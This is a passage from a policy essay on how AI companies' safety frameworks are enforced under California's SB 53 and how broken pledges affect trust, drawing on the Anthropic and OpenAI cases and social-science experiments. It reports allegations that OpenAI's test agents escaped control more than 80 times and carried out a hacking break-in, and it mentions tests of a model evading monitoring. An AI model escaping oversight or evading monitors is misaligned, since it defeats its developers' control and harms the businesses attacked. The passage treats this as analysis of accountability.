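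The law penalises a company for violating the framework it has in force, but it also lets the company change that framework whenever it likes, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In Clayton and Schaab's model, the central bank could be trusted to change its target because it had to do so one period ahead. SB 53 requires no such notice. A company could apparently relax a threshold in the week its model crossed it and publish its reasons a few weeks later, although a dishonest explanation might count as a misleading statement.

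### The Midas Project's two complaints

The first public test of SB 53 came in February 2026, within weeks of the law taking effect, when the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards required by OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the company argued the model could not act autonomously over long periods, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

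The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. If it had sued, OpenAI's claim that the wording was ambiguous might have helped less than expected. SB 53's exception for reasonable, good-faith conduct covers only a company's statements, so a company that honestly misread its own framework would still have failed to comply with it. But a court would first have to decide what the framework meant, and vague drafting would make that harder.

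The September complaint is much simpler. It concerns the Frontier Governance Framework, a separate document that OpenAI published in May 2026 to meet its legal obligations. OpenAI committed in it to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers in each of four categories: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini reports that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing any risk tiers for them.

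OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fitted particular regulations. For hacking, this is a reasonable defence of the substance, though not of the paperwork, because OpenAI had told the public that Astra was "Critical", which is at least as informative as a tier. The defence is weaker for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no such category. OpenAI did publish tests of whether Astra could evade monitoring, but readers had no overall rating of the danger to compare with the safeguards.

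The Midas Project alleged at least three violations. If a court agreed and imposed the maximum fine for three, OpenAI would owe $3 million. That is about $4 for every $1 million of the company's value, which Gallagher put at $730 billion earlier in the year. Public reports up to early December mention no fine over the missing tiers.

### Lawsuits over misleading assurances

Laws against deceptive business practices long predate AI and can apply even to a company that has published no framework. They apply more easily to what a company says it is doing than to what it promises to do. A company that sincerely promises to pause and later changes its mind has not necessarily deceived anyone, but a company that says it monitors every dangerous experiment when it doesn't probably has.

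California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, brought the second kind of case. At the end of September, he subpoenaed OpenAI for information as part of a formal investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November. The first page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53.

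Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while removing safeguards from them and missing signs that they had escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, and says it admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the further accusation that OpenAI obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas largely with blog posts, public information and redacted messages.

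OpenAI's spokesman said the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He added that the company took the problem seriously and would keep working with the Attorney General, according to Barmann (2026) in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

If the state wins, it will have shown that breaking safety assurances can bring penalties. But one of its two legal grounds, public nuisance, concerns the danger itself and would apply even to a company that had promised nothing. The case also came about only because of a two-and-a-half-day attack on another business. The Midas Project's earlier complaints, about missing safeguards in February and missing risk assessments in September, had much less visible effect.

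Campaigners have also used the unfair competition law. Four days before Bonta sued, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits filed the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They want a court to halt further development of advanced models, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The defendants have very different records on safety pledges, so a company would have little reason to think a better record would have kept it out of court.

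Florida's June 2026 suit against OpenAI relies more directly on what the company said. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the state accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave users dangerous medical advice and helped some of them plan killings. The marketing accusation concerns advertising for a consumer product, and OpenAI could have avoided it by saying less about safety, without making ChatGPT any safer.

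An official can also extract promises when a company needs something from the state. In October 2025, after negotiating with OpenAI over its restructuring plan, Bonta announced concessions that he said would ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Thirteen months later he was suing the company for putting growth ahead of safety. The concessions had evidently not satisfied him, but because of the negotiations, his office had long been familiar with OpenAI by the time of the break-in.

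### British lawmakers and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Politicians can put public pressure on a company even when they have no legal powers over it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, in March 2025 and described the release as experimental. It published a short summary of the model's safety tests about three weeks later and a fuller report at the end of April. That August, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties accused Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments it made at the Seoul summit. They asked for a fixed timetable for safety reports and for the names of the government bodies and outside testers involved. TIME reported the letter and Google's reply that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers had examined the model.

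Google faced no penalty because the Seoul commitments were voluntary. It did publish a summary of Gemini 3 Pro's safety tests on the day it launched the model in November 2025. The letter may have helped, but Google also had new European rules to consider, and California's SB 53 was due to take effect six weeks later.

Questions about Google's compliance continued after this improvement. On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. Gallagher writes that when the Midas Project asked about them, a spokesperson answered that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week after the release, Google launched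 a new frontier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with its own safety summary. Gallagher infers that the updated mode had been running on this model from the start, which would mean that Google cited tests of the old model while the public was already using the new one.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) now requires roughly what the British lawmakers wanted, because a developer must publish its summary no later than the model's release. The argument over "experimental" releases could still return, because the bill doesn't count giving outsiders access to a model as deployment if the access is mainly for developing or evaluating it. Google could hardly claim that purpose for a model it offers to millions of people, but it might for a smaller preview.

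### What staff can do

Employees know things that outsiders cannot find out, such as how much computing power OpenAI's superalignment team really received. In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and only weak obligations to share what they knew about the risks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the letter in its analysis of SB 1047, the stricter bill that the governor later vetoed. Bonta's complaint against OpenAI also quotes a warning from current and former employees about losing control of AI in the near future.

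SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. Developers may not punish them for telling the authorities or their managers about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel for reports. Legislators removed contractors from this protection. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, but can win only a court order and legal fees, according to Regulatory Oversight (2025).

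The law protects an employee who reports that the company has violated its legally required framework, but not necessarily one who reports that it has broken a more demanding voluntary policy. The second employee would need to show that the conduct posed a "specific and substantial danger" or find protection in another law. Anthropic staff can report suspected violations of the RSP anonymously, as Williams and Freund note, but those reports go to the company. Nobody outside government can yet tell how often staff have used the new state route, because the Attorney General's first anonymised summary is not due until January 2027.

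### A law that rewards writing less

Under SB 53, a company that promises outside testing before every release commits a violation if it skips a test, but a company that promises only to consider outside testing does not. Each added promise is another the company can be sued for breaking, so its lawyers have good reason to recommend a short document full of qualifications.

Two companies have since put their legal obligations in one document and their fuller policy in another.

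| Company | Voluntary policy | Document written for regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | RSP, with detailed safeguards | Frontier Compliance Framework, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached, according to Gallagher |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, with a duty to halt at "Critical" | Frontier Governance Framework, with three tiers in four categories and safeguards for each tier |

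Anthropic fits the prediction well. It had endorsed SB 53, but just before the law took effect, it published the thinner compliance document instead of submitting the RSP. Gallagher calls the result a dual-track system, in which the detailed promises aren't legally binding and the binding ones are vague. She adds that an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance with the document, because the company designed it to be easy to satisfy.

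I doubt, though, that putting the RSP itself under SB 53 would have preserved the pause commitment. Anthropic could still have removed the commitment in February 2026 by publishing the new text with a justification, which it did anyway. The choice of document does matter for the promises that remain in the RSP, such as maintaining ASL-3 protections, because the state can't fine Anthropic for failing to comply with a document it hasn't designated.

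OpenAI's case is less clear-cut. Its regulatory document covers manipulation and loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework does not, so here OpenAI wrote more for regulators than for itself. This is probably because the EU's Code of Practice names the same four risks and expects companies to assess them all, which leaves less room to shorten the document. But the extra detail also exposed OpenAI to the September complaint, in which the Midas Project pointed out that the promised tiers were missing. That gives the next company to draft such a document a reason to promise less.

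The split has also made the status of the older policy uncertain. In February the Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as the document that SB 53 enforced. Since May, OpenAI has been able to argue that SB 53 enforces the newer document instead. If so, breaking the duty to halt at "Critical" would not by itself be a violation. OpenAI would still run a risk if it falsely claimed to follow the Preparedness Framework, because the ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk.

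The fines are tiny, and if $1 million is too little to make OpenAI comply, it is also too little to make Anthropic write a thinner document. I think the incentive comes mostly from other legal risks. An official finding that a company broke a safety law would embarrass it, an investigation would open its internal records, and other plaintiffs could use both. These consequences are uncertain and potentially large, and lawyers try to remove that sort of risk in advance.

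Raising the fines would therefore make companies follow their frameworks more carefully but, unless legislators set minimum contents, put less in them. Gallagher reports that the policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that leaving the contents open is a strength, because the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to define the best standards. Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write the technical rules, but she doesn't think companies should either. Her model is American accounting, where an expert nonprofit writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees it.

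### Who noticed the missed climate targets?

AI companies have had only a few years to break promises. Many more companies set emissions targets for 2020, and that date has passed. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Nature Climate Change, 2025), Jiang, Kim and Lu used company disclosures to trace the outcomes of these targets at 1,041 firms.

| Outcome by 2020 | Firms | Share |
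|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 | 61% |
| Missed it | 88 | 8% |
| Stopped reporting on it | 320 | 31% |

More than three times as many firms let their targets disappear as reported missing them. Jiang and colleagues found no significant fall in share prices at the 88 firms that missed their targets, and no significant change in the tone of their media coverage, their environmental ratings or shareholder proposals about the environment. By contrast, firms' coverage and ratings had improved when they first announced the targets.

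The study included only 88 failures, so it could have missed a modest penalty, and journalists were also busy covering the pandemic in 2020. The result is still discouraging for anyone who expects embarrassment to enforce ambitious promises. It seems to give companies a reason to announce ambitious targets for the praise and stop mentioning them if they go badly.

AI companies would find it harder to drop a promise unnoticed, because there are far fewer of them and METR and the Midas Project track their policies. Reporters covered Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment immediately. People notice broken promises and point them out, but until the break-ins of 2026, companies faced few consequences for them.

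### Empty promises and the people who use them

Governments that ratify human rights treaties face even less enforcement than AI companies do, and the research on them is more mixed. *Human Rights in a Globalizing World: The Paradox of Empty Promises* (Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, 2005) compared about 150 states between 1976 and 1999 to see whether governments that had ratified more of the main United Nations treaties used less repression, such as torture, political imprisonment and state killings.

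On average, governments that had ratified more human rights treaties were somewhat more repressive. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui suggest that many governments signed to look respectable, without any serious risk of punishment. But states whose citizens belonged to more international nongovernmental organisations treated people better. Even treaties that governments signed insincerely helped establish standards that campaigners could use against them.

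The second half of the argument doesn't show that each government's own promise was necessary. The benefit came from links to campaigners, who could press a government using norms that other states had accepted. An AI company might face the same pressure without having promised anything. Bonta's nuisance claim and the nonprofits' suit against five companies roughly fit this pattern, but the British letter about Gemini depended on Google having signed the commitments at Seoul.

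The finding that countries which ratified human rights treaties had worse practices has been challenged. The political scientist Christopher Fariss has shown that human rights monitors grew stricter over the decades, counting as abuse things that earlier reports had not, so a country's score could worsen even if its behavior did not. After he corrected for this, ratification was associated with better practices. Neither result establishes what effect the treaties had, because governments choose whether to sign them.

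His correction is also relevant to counts of broken AI promises. The Midas Project, journalists and now a state prosecutor examine these companies far more closely than anyone did in 2023, so a longer list of breaches could partly reflect better monitoring. Some of the alleged breaches also exist only because a company had promised something specific enough to check.

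## What does a broken promise do to trust and to later promises?

People may be less likely to believe a company's next pledge after it abandons one, even if no court fines it. In the worked example, a large enough loss of credibility cancels the ambitious pledge's advantage. Psychologists and political scientists have measured how people react to broken promises, mostly by asking students or online volunteers to judge a partner, a politician or a president. Some experiments support the usual warning that broken promises destroy trust, but one set suggests that people prefer a high standard that is broken to a low one that is kept.

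### Falling short and going further

*Worth Keeping but Not Exceeding* (Gneezy and Epley, 2014) compared broken, kept and exceeded promises. Chicago Booth's *Don't bother doing more than you promised* describes one of the experiments, in which 60 undergraduates earned money for each puzzle solved. There were 40 puzzles, too many for one person, so each student had a partner who promised to solve 10. The researchers had the partners solve 5, 10 or 15. Students whose partners solved 15 were no happier than those whose partners solved the promised 10, and didn't think their partners had worked any harder.

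Breaking a promise affected participants' happiness much more than exceeding one. Chicago Booth Review's *Why businesses should work to keep their promises* reports that, on a scale from −5 to 5, participants rated their happiness at about −3 after a broken promise, 4 after a kept one and 3 after an exceeded one. A critic in Big Think's *Why you should be skeptical of a new study* objected that the puzzles in one experiment consisted of counting zeros in tables, and that participants in the other experiments only imagined or remembered a promise. He added that people who will never meet again have little reason to reward generosity.

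Gneezy and Epley also kept the promise the same and varied how much help was given. With an ambitious or a modest pledge, the promise varies while the work may stay the same. For example, a company might do 15 units of work whether it promises 10 or 20. If people judge the work against the promise, the company does better to promise 10. But it then gains little goodwill from doing more than 10, so it has one less reason to do the other 5.

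### Leaders who back down

Political scientists use the term *audience cost* for the support a leader loses at home by making a threat and then backing down. Tomz (2007) measured it in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, using experiments inside opinion surveys. Participants read that a foreign country had invaded its neighbour. In one version the president stayed out from the start, and in another the president threatened to use force and then didn't. Since the United States stayed out in both, any difference in approval came from the empty threat. Tomz found that backing down lowered approval under a wide range of conditions.

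Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) report in *Backing Out or Backing In?* that this loss of approval was 16 percentage points in the original study. They repeated the experiment online with 2,226 Americans and added a scenario in which the president promised to stay out of the war and then joined it.

| What the president said | What the president did | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Would stay out | Stayed out | 51% |
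| Would use force | Stayed out | 29% |
| Would use force | Stayed out, citing new information | 65% |
| Would use force | Used force | 53% |
| Would stay out | Used force | 41% |
| Would stay out | Used force, citing new information | 51% |

The president lost 22 points for an empty threat and 12 for breaking a promise to stay out. A broken pause commitment is closer to the second, because the company promises to hold back and then goes ahead. Levy and colleagues suggest that the second penalty may have been smaller because participants took "stay out" to mean "stay out for now", or assumed that something had changed. They also suggest that people punish a broken threat more because it specifies exactly what would trigger action, which makes the inconsistency easier to see. Anthropic's old policy specified its triggers in detail, so the smaller penalty may not apply to it.

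In the experiment, new information removed the penalty for joining the war and turned the penalty for backing down into a reward. Anthropic also said it had learned since 2023 how hard it was to test for dangerous abilities and how little governments would do. But participants read that military experts agreed with the president, whereas experts disagreed about Anthropic. Participants also had no reason to doubt the story they were given. People outside an AI company have to decide whether its stated reason is the real one, and Karnofsky's admission that no sudden change prompted the rewrite makes that harder.

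The penalty also depends on whether people wanted the leader to follow through. *Trade Rage*, a survey experiment on trade disputes, reports that Americans disapproved of a president who threatened tariffs but generally supported backing down. Several of Anthropic's critics similarly blamed the company for its promise but agreed that it should not pause alone.

Even a real penalty for breaking a promise may not be enough to make someone keep it. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, point out that Tomz did not compare the support a leader loses by backing down with the support lost by going to war. If the leader would lose more support by going to war, the leader will back down. An AI company may likewise break a promise to pause if it expects that pausing would make it lose its place among the leading developers.

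### Why people dislike hypocrites

A company that breaks an ambitious promise may look worse than one that never made it, because it has also taken credit it didn't deserve. *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers and colleagues, 2017) tested this explanation in a series of online studies. The first had 619 participants, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*. They read about people such as a student who cheated in an exam and an athlete who took drugs. They thought better of a character who condemned the wrongdoing when they didn't know how that character behaved. In the second study, condemning bad behaviour improved a character's reputation more than claiming not to engage in it.

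Participants in the third study thought less of someone who downloaded music illegally and condemned the practice than of someone who did it and falsely denied it. In the fourth, some characters condemned a wrong but admitted that they sometimes committed it. Participants judged these "honest hypocrites" no more harshly than people who did the same thing and said nothing. In the last study, admitting to a different wrong of equal seriousness didn't help. Jordan and colleagues conclude that people resent hypocrites for giving a false impression of their own behavior, and that an admission helps only if it corrects that impression.

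An AI company would resemble an honest hypocrite if it said, when making a promise, that it might not keep it. Anthropic's first policy did allow amendments, but several employees gave people the impression that its commitments were much firmer. Anthropic corrected that impression when it openly withdrew the promise in February 2026, after benefiting from the impression for more than two years. The honest hypocrites in the fourth study made no such late correction, so the study is only a rough guide to how people will judge Anthropic.

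### When the broken high standard wins

Jordan and colleagues compared hypocrites with people who kept quiet. In six studies with 3,545 participants, *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* (Huppert, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) compared hypocrites with people who openly held a lower standard, a comparison closer to the choice between an ambitious pledge and a modest one.

In the first of five experiments, 1,021 people read an interview with an invented politician, who said either that it was never acceptable for a politician to lie or that it sometimes was. Participants then learned that he had lied about where his campaign money came from. They considered him more hypocritical if he had said lying was never acceptable, but also more moral, and they were more willing to vote for him. Across the five experiments, the gap in moral judgements ranged from 0.34 to 0.71 standard deviations, a moderate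 effect.

Huppert and colleagues' explanation is that, even after the politician had lied, participants took his absolute statement as a sign that he would usually be honest. In the first study, the flexible statement lowered expectations of future honesty but also made the politician seem less hypocritical, and the first effect mattered more than four times as much to moral judgements as the second. Later experiments measured opinions before and after participants learned of the lie. Their opinion of the speaker with the absolute standard fell somewhat, but it was still higher than their opinion of the flexible speaker.

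The result didn't depend on participants having strict standards themselves. Only about a tenth of people in two pilot studies believed that lying was never acceptable, and participants who thought it was sometimes acceptable still gave lower ratings to a speaker who said so. In one pilot, 29 per cent said they would take the absolute position in public to gain trust, although only 10 per cent held it in private.

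If the public judges AI companies this way, a company that breaks an ambitious promise could end up with a better reputation than one that keeps a modest promise. That would not make the ambitious promise better for anyone else. Both politicians told the same lie, so the extra trust in one of them came only from what he said, and an AI company that gained trust this way would have succeeded at safety-washing.

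The comparison with Anthropic is also imperfect because the politician never took back what he said, while Anthropic replaced a near-absolute promise with a flexible one and explained why. Taken literally, the results suggest that Anthropic would have kept more public trust by leaving the old promise in place and breaking it later. Companies therefore have a reason to hide retreats from their promises, but a hostile reaction to an open retreat doesn't show that the company should have hidden it.

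Saying nothing might protect a reputation better than either kind of commitment. Huppert and colleagues found that people judged the flexible speaker more harshly than one who took no position, and Jordan and colleagues found the same about the hypocrite. Large AI developers no longer have that option, since California and the EU expect them to publish a framework.

### How trust recovers

A company will go on making promises after it breaks one, so its reputation after a single breach is only part of the problem. *Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) followed trust over seven rounds of a game with 262 participants, nearly all aged between 19 and 22. In each round, a participant could keep $6 or pass it to a partner, in which case it tripled to $18 and the partner decided how much to return. Participants believed the partner was another person, but the researchers had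 arranged for the partner to return nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later round.

In the first two rounds, half the participants received written promises that the partner would return $12. The other half received no promise and lost their money in the same way. Before the third round, some participants in each half received a new promise to return $9 every time, an apology, or both.

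| | No earlier false promises | Earlier false promises |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in passing in round 3 after a new promise | 58 points | About 7 points |
| Trust at the end with no new promise or apology, out of 7 | 3.48 | 2.21 |
| Trust at the end after a new promise alone, out of 7 | 4.77 | 2.65 |

Participants whose partner had made no early promises regained trust after several fair rounds, even if the partner never said anything, but those who had received false promises didn't fully regain it. Schweitzer and colleagues estimate that the early false promises reduced the long-run chance of passing the money by 37 percentage points, though with a wide margin of error. The false promises also reduced the immediate effect of a new promise by almost nine-tenths. The apology made no significant difference to whether participants passed the money, perhaps because it offered neither an explanation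 nor compensation.

In the second round, the false promises made participants about 35 percentage points more likely to pass the money, and the partner earned more early on but less later. An ambitious safety pledge can affect a company in the same way, gaining it trust while the pledge stands and losing it trust after the breach. Whether the company comes out ahead depends on how long it must keep dealing with the same people.

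These results are the best experimental support for the worry that broken promises weaken later ones, but the breach was extreme. The partner broke each promise within minutes, kept all the money and gave no reason. Anthropic withdrew its promise openly, before the promise required a pause, and gave reasons. People who think the company meant what it said in 2023 have less reason to discount its next promise than the participants had to discount their partner's.

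What people think caused a breach also affects how they respond to an apology. Schweitzer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants judged a job applicant accused of filing an incorrect tax return for a previous employer. An apology restored more trust than a denial when the applicant was accused of incompetence, but a denial worked better when the accusation was dishonesty. This gives companies a reason to present a broken promise as one they were unable to keep. Anthropic could say it was unable to protect against state hackers, but not that it was unable to pause.

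The game made trust easier to recover by showing participants what their partner would have returned even in rounds when they kept their money. But someone who has stopped trusting an AI company may stop following what it does, and much of what it does is secret anyway.

### Staff, rivals, regulators and the public

Participants in these experiments judged one person or government, usually once, based on facts the researchers gave them. An AI company deals with the same employees, competitors and officials for years. These groups know different things about the company and need its promises for different purposes.

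Employees can often see whether a company is trying to keep a promise, and they can leave if it isn't. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits joined the company because of a particular responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, losing employees' trust would do a company serious harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the tactic but suspects that some candidates praise a practice to fit in. That would make recruitment a less reliable measure of trust.

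Rivals mainly need to predict what Anthropic will do. If they believed the old pause commitment, they thought Anthropic might stop while they continued, which gave them little reason to slow down. Their loss of belief in that promise may therefore have done little harm. It would do more harm if the leading companies tried to agree on a joint slowdown, because each would have to believe that the others would keep their word when doing so became difficult.

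When regulators no longer trust a company's word, they can demand evidence, as California's Attorney General did from OpenAI, or ask for new legal powers. A general loss of trust could improve policy if it persuaded legislators to stop relying on voluntary promises. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues along these lines that governments should be able to block dangerous models. He expects officials to face difficult judgement calls, but thinks that is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

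Most of the public will never read a safety framework, so the experiments with politicians probably apply best to the public's reaction. To measure that reaction to Anthropic's reversal, researchers would need to question the same people before and after February 2026. They would also need to ask about a company that hadn't changed its policy, because opinions of the whole industry may have shifted in the same period.

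Nine months after dropping the pause commitment, Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest stock market debut on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The reversal evidently didn't frighten investors away, but their behavior is poor evidence about trust in a company's safety promises. Some investors may have welcomed the reversal, since a company that has promised to stop selling new models under certain conditions is a riskier investment.

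### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

On 30 November, eleven days after that debut, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training. He said the company wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human intentions. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if the work wasn't good enough by January.

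Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The wait, which Anthropic describes as an experiment, is meant as a first step towards preventing AI systems from building ever better successors without human guidance. Amodei hopes to "formalize" such steps over time, but for now no binding pledge requires Anthropic to repeat either of them.

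The announcement is a useful test of how far a company can be trusted after it has dropped a major promise. In February, Anthropic said that pausing alone made little sense while competitors continued. In November, it unilaterally slowed part of its work, although Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, called the announcement a step in the right direction but said it did not go far enough. In its model, the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait while AI was speeding up AI research, the wait would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly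 all white-collar work by about four weeks. Lifland also sees value in practising the technique, since Amodei wants legislators to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

In his response, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't, and that outsiders can't always tell when circumstances left it no choice. He also considers the standard that Anthropic wants other companies to match "woefully inadequate". If he is right, even a company that reliably keeps its promises may not be doing enough.

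Readers on LessWrong were divided over the pause in the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). In the highest-rated comment, one reader argued that the pause was more than a delay, because Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. In the next, another asked whether anyone could know that it wasn't safety-washing, since Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and be using its computers for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. A third replied that an employee would probably expose a fake delay. A fourth thought that Anthropic would not sacrifice people's trust for such a small gain, at least until it was within months of superintelligence.

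None of the five comments mentioned the abandoned pause commitment, though five are too few to be representative. The sceptics asked whether the delay was real and what explained its timing. People might have asked the same questions about a company that had never broken a commitment, so these doubts are weak evidence that the February reversal had damaged Anthropic's credibility.

### Can costly action replace a lost promise?

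An action can be more convincing than a promise because the company has already made the sacrifice. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His view is compatible with Lifland's estimate of two or three days, since a delay can hurt Anthropic commercially without postponing the arrival of dangerous AI by much. Investors did not seem alarmed. ABC News reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, though a one-day rise in a newly listed company could have had other causes.

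The delay also shows that Anthropic can slow down without a rule requiring it to. This slightly weakens the case for the old pause commitment, under which the company never paused. But the commitment may have helped create the security teams and habits that made a later delay possible. By November, Anthropic was also under more public pressure and had seen OpenAI slow down first.

An action can restore trust only if people can see it. Participants in Schweitzer's game knew how much money their partner returned, but outsiders can't see whether a company has started a training run, or whether it had planned to start in November. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. If they confirmed when training had been due to start and when it did start, they would answer the most popular sceptical question on LessWrong. Evaluators have already produced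 findings that complicate the company's account of itself. ABC News reports that a few weeks before the announcement, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

Even if everyone believes the delay is real, it does only part of what a promise does. Rivals and legislators can infer little from it about what Anthropic will do with the model once training starts in January. If the company never slows down again, they can't accuse it of breaking its word. An employee who wants the next model delayed can cite this delay as a precedent, but has no rule to cite.

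This matters more for the 14-day wait than for the pretraining delay, which will have had most of its effect by the time it ends. Lifland's estimate for the wait assumes that Anthropic applies it repeatedly, including when a rival is close behind and waiting two weeks seems hardest. Because the wait is an experiment, Anthropic can drop it at that point without breaking any promise. It could earn back some trust by keeping to the wait for several models in a row and letting the evaluators confirm it, much as the partner in the game did by returning $9 round after round. Until then, Anthropic's word is almost the only evidence that it will wait next time.

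## Can a demanding pledge do harm while it still stands?

In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Oliver Habryka recalls an argument he had repeatedly while Anthropic's pause commitment was in force. People told him that it was vital to beat China to powerful AI. When he answered that China could simply steal the weights, they replied that it couldn't, because Anthropic had committed to withstanding state hackers. Habryka thinks some people would have chosen different strategies if everyone had known that such security was out of reach. If he is right, the promise did harm before Anthropic had withdrawn anything, because people believed it.

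### Credit that arrives before the work

A company can gain a reputation for safety on the day it publishes a pledge, long before anyone can check its conduct. Huppert and colleagues' experiments suggest that people take an absolute statement as evidence of character.

The credit can affect where people work and what they campaign for. One commenter on Karnofsky's post wrote that people had made career decisions because of the pause commitment. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in this, but he had seen few specifics about who had promised what, or who had relied on it. Another commenter had discussed top-level security with funders and policy researchers and never heard them mention the RSP. Habryka replied that he meant people outside computer security, such as safety researchers and leaders in the effective altruism movement. If so, the people misled were mainly those least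 able to judge the promise.

Karnofsky admits that when he was promoting these policies in 2023, he already thought it would be impossible to protect model weights from states if transformative AI arrived very soon. He still saw value in agreeing that this protection was desirable and starting work on it, and he expected companies to push back on targets they couldn't meet. He didn't foresee that people would treat the targets as firm promises. So a company's reputation can be better than its conduct even if nobody sets out to deceive.

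Google's pledge on weapons shows how a company might benefit from the timing of a promise. In 2018, after employees protested against a military project, Google announced that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. If the pledge calmed staff, it did so when their protests had the most force. By 2021 Google had a $1.2 billion contract with Israel, and it later fired employees who protested against the contract. It dropped the pledge in 2025. Wildeford sees a wider pattern of companies making bold promises under scrutiny and retreating when the pressure eases.

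### Did pledges take the place of regulation?

Legislators have limited time, and a company's pledge gives them a reason to spend it on something else. The pledge also gives lobbyists an argument for waiting to see whether voluntary measures work. A reader of Wildeford's article added that AI moves too fast for people to be falsely reassured for any length of time, so voluntary commitments could be worse than useless.

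Wildeford regards voluntary commitments as a normal stage on the way to law. Airlines adopted safety practices through their trade associations that later became the basis of federal rules. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* similarly argues that voluntary action isn't enough, but that it makes effective regulation easier by giving regulators information about existing practice. The laws that now require safety frameworks partly support this, but they don't show whether legislators would have passed something stricter if companies had promised nothing. Aviation also had decades to make the transition, and Wildeford doubts that AI will have as long.

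Habryka's complaint is more about campaigners than legislators. Around 2023, he says, people worried about AI had to choose between pushing for direct limits on development and persuading companies and governments to adopt if-then policies. He estimates that around 60 per cent of the AI safety community's talent and funding went to the second plan, and he calls that effort a huge waste. It included the evaluation groups METR and Apollo, which were supposed to measure when a model had crossed a threshold.

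Several people disputed the share. One commenter pointed to all the research on preventing AI systems from pursuing unintended aims. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, said only two or three of its staff had worked full-time on technical AI safety before joining. Another commenter then listed fourteen people at METR who had earlier ties to the field, and Barnes clarified that she had meant only full-time technical jobs. Karnofsky said work on evaluations had begun before if-then commitments, had other uses and had probably always attracted more resources.

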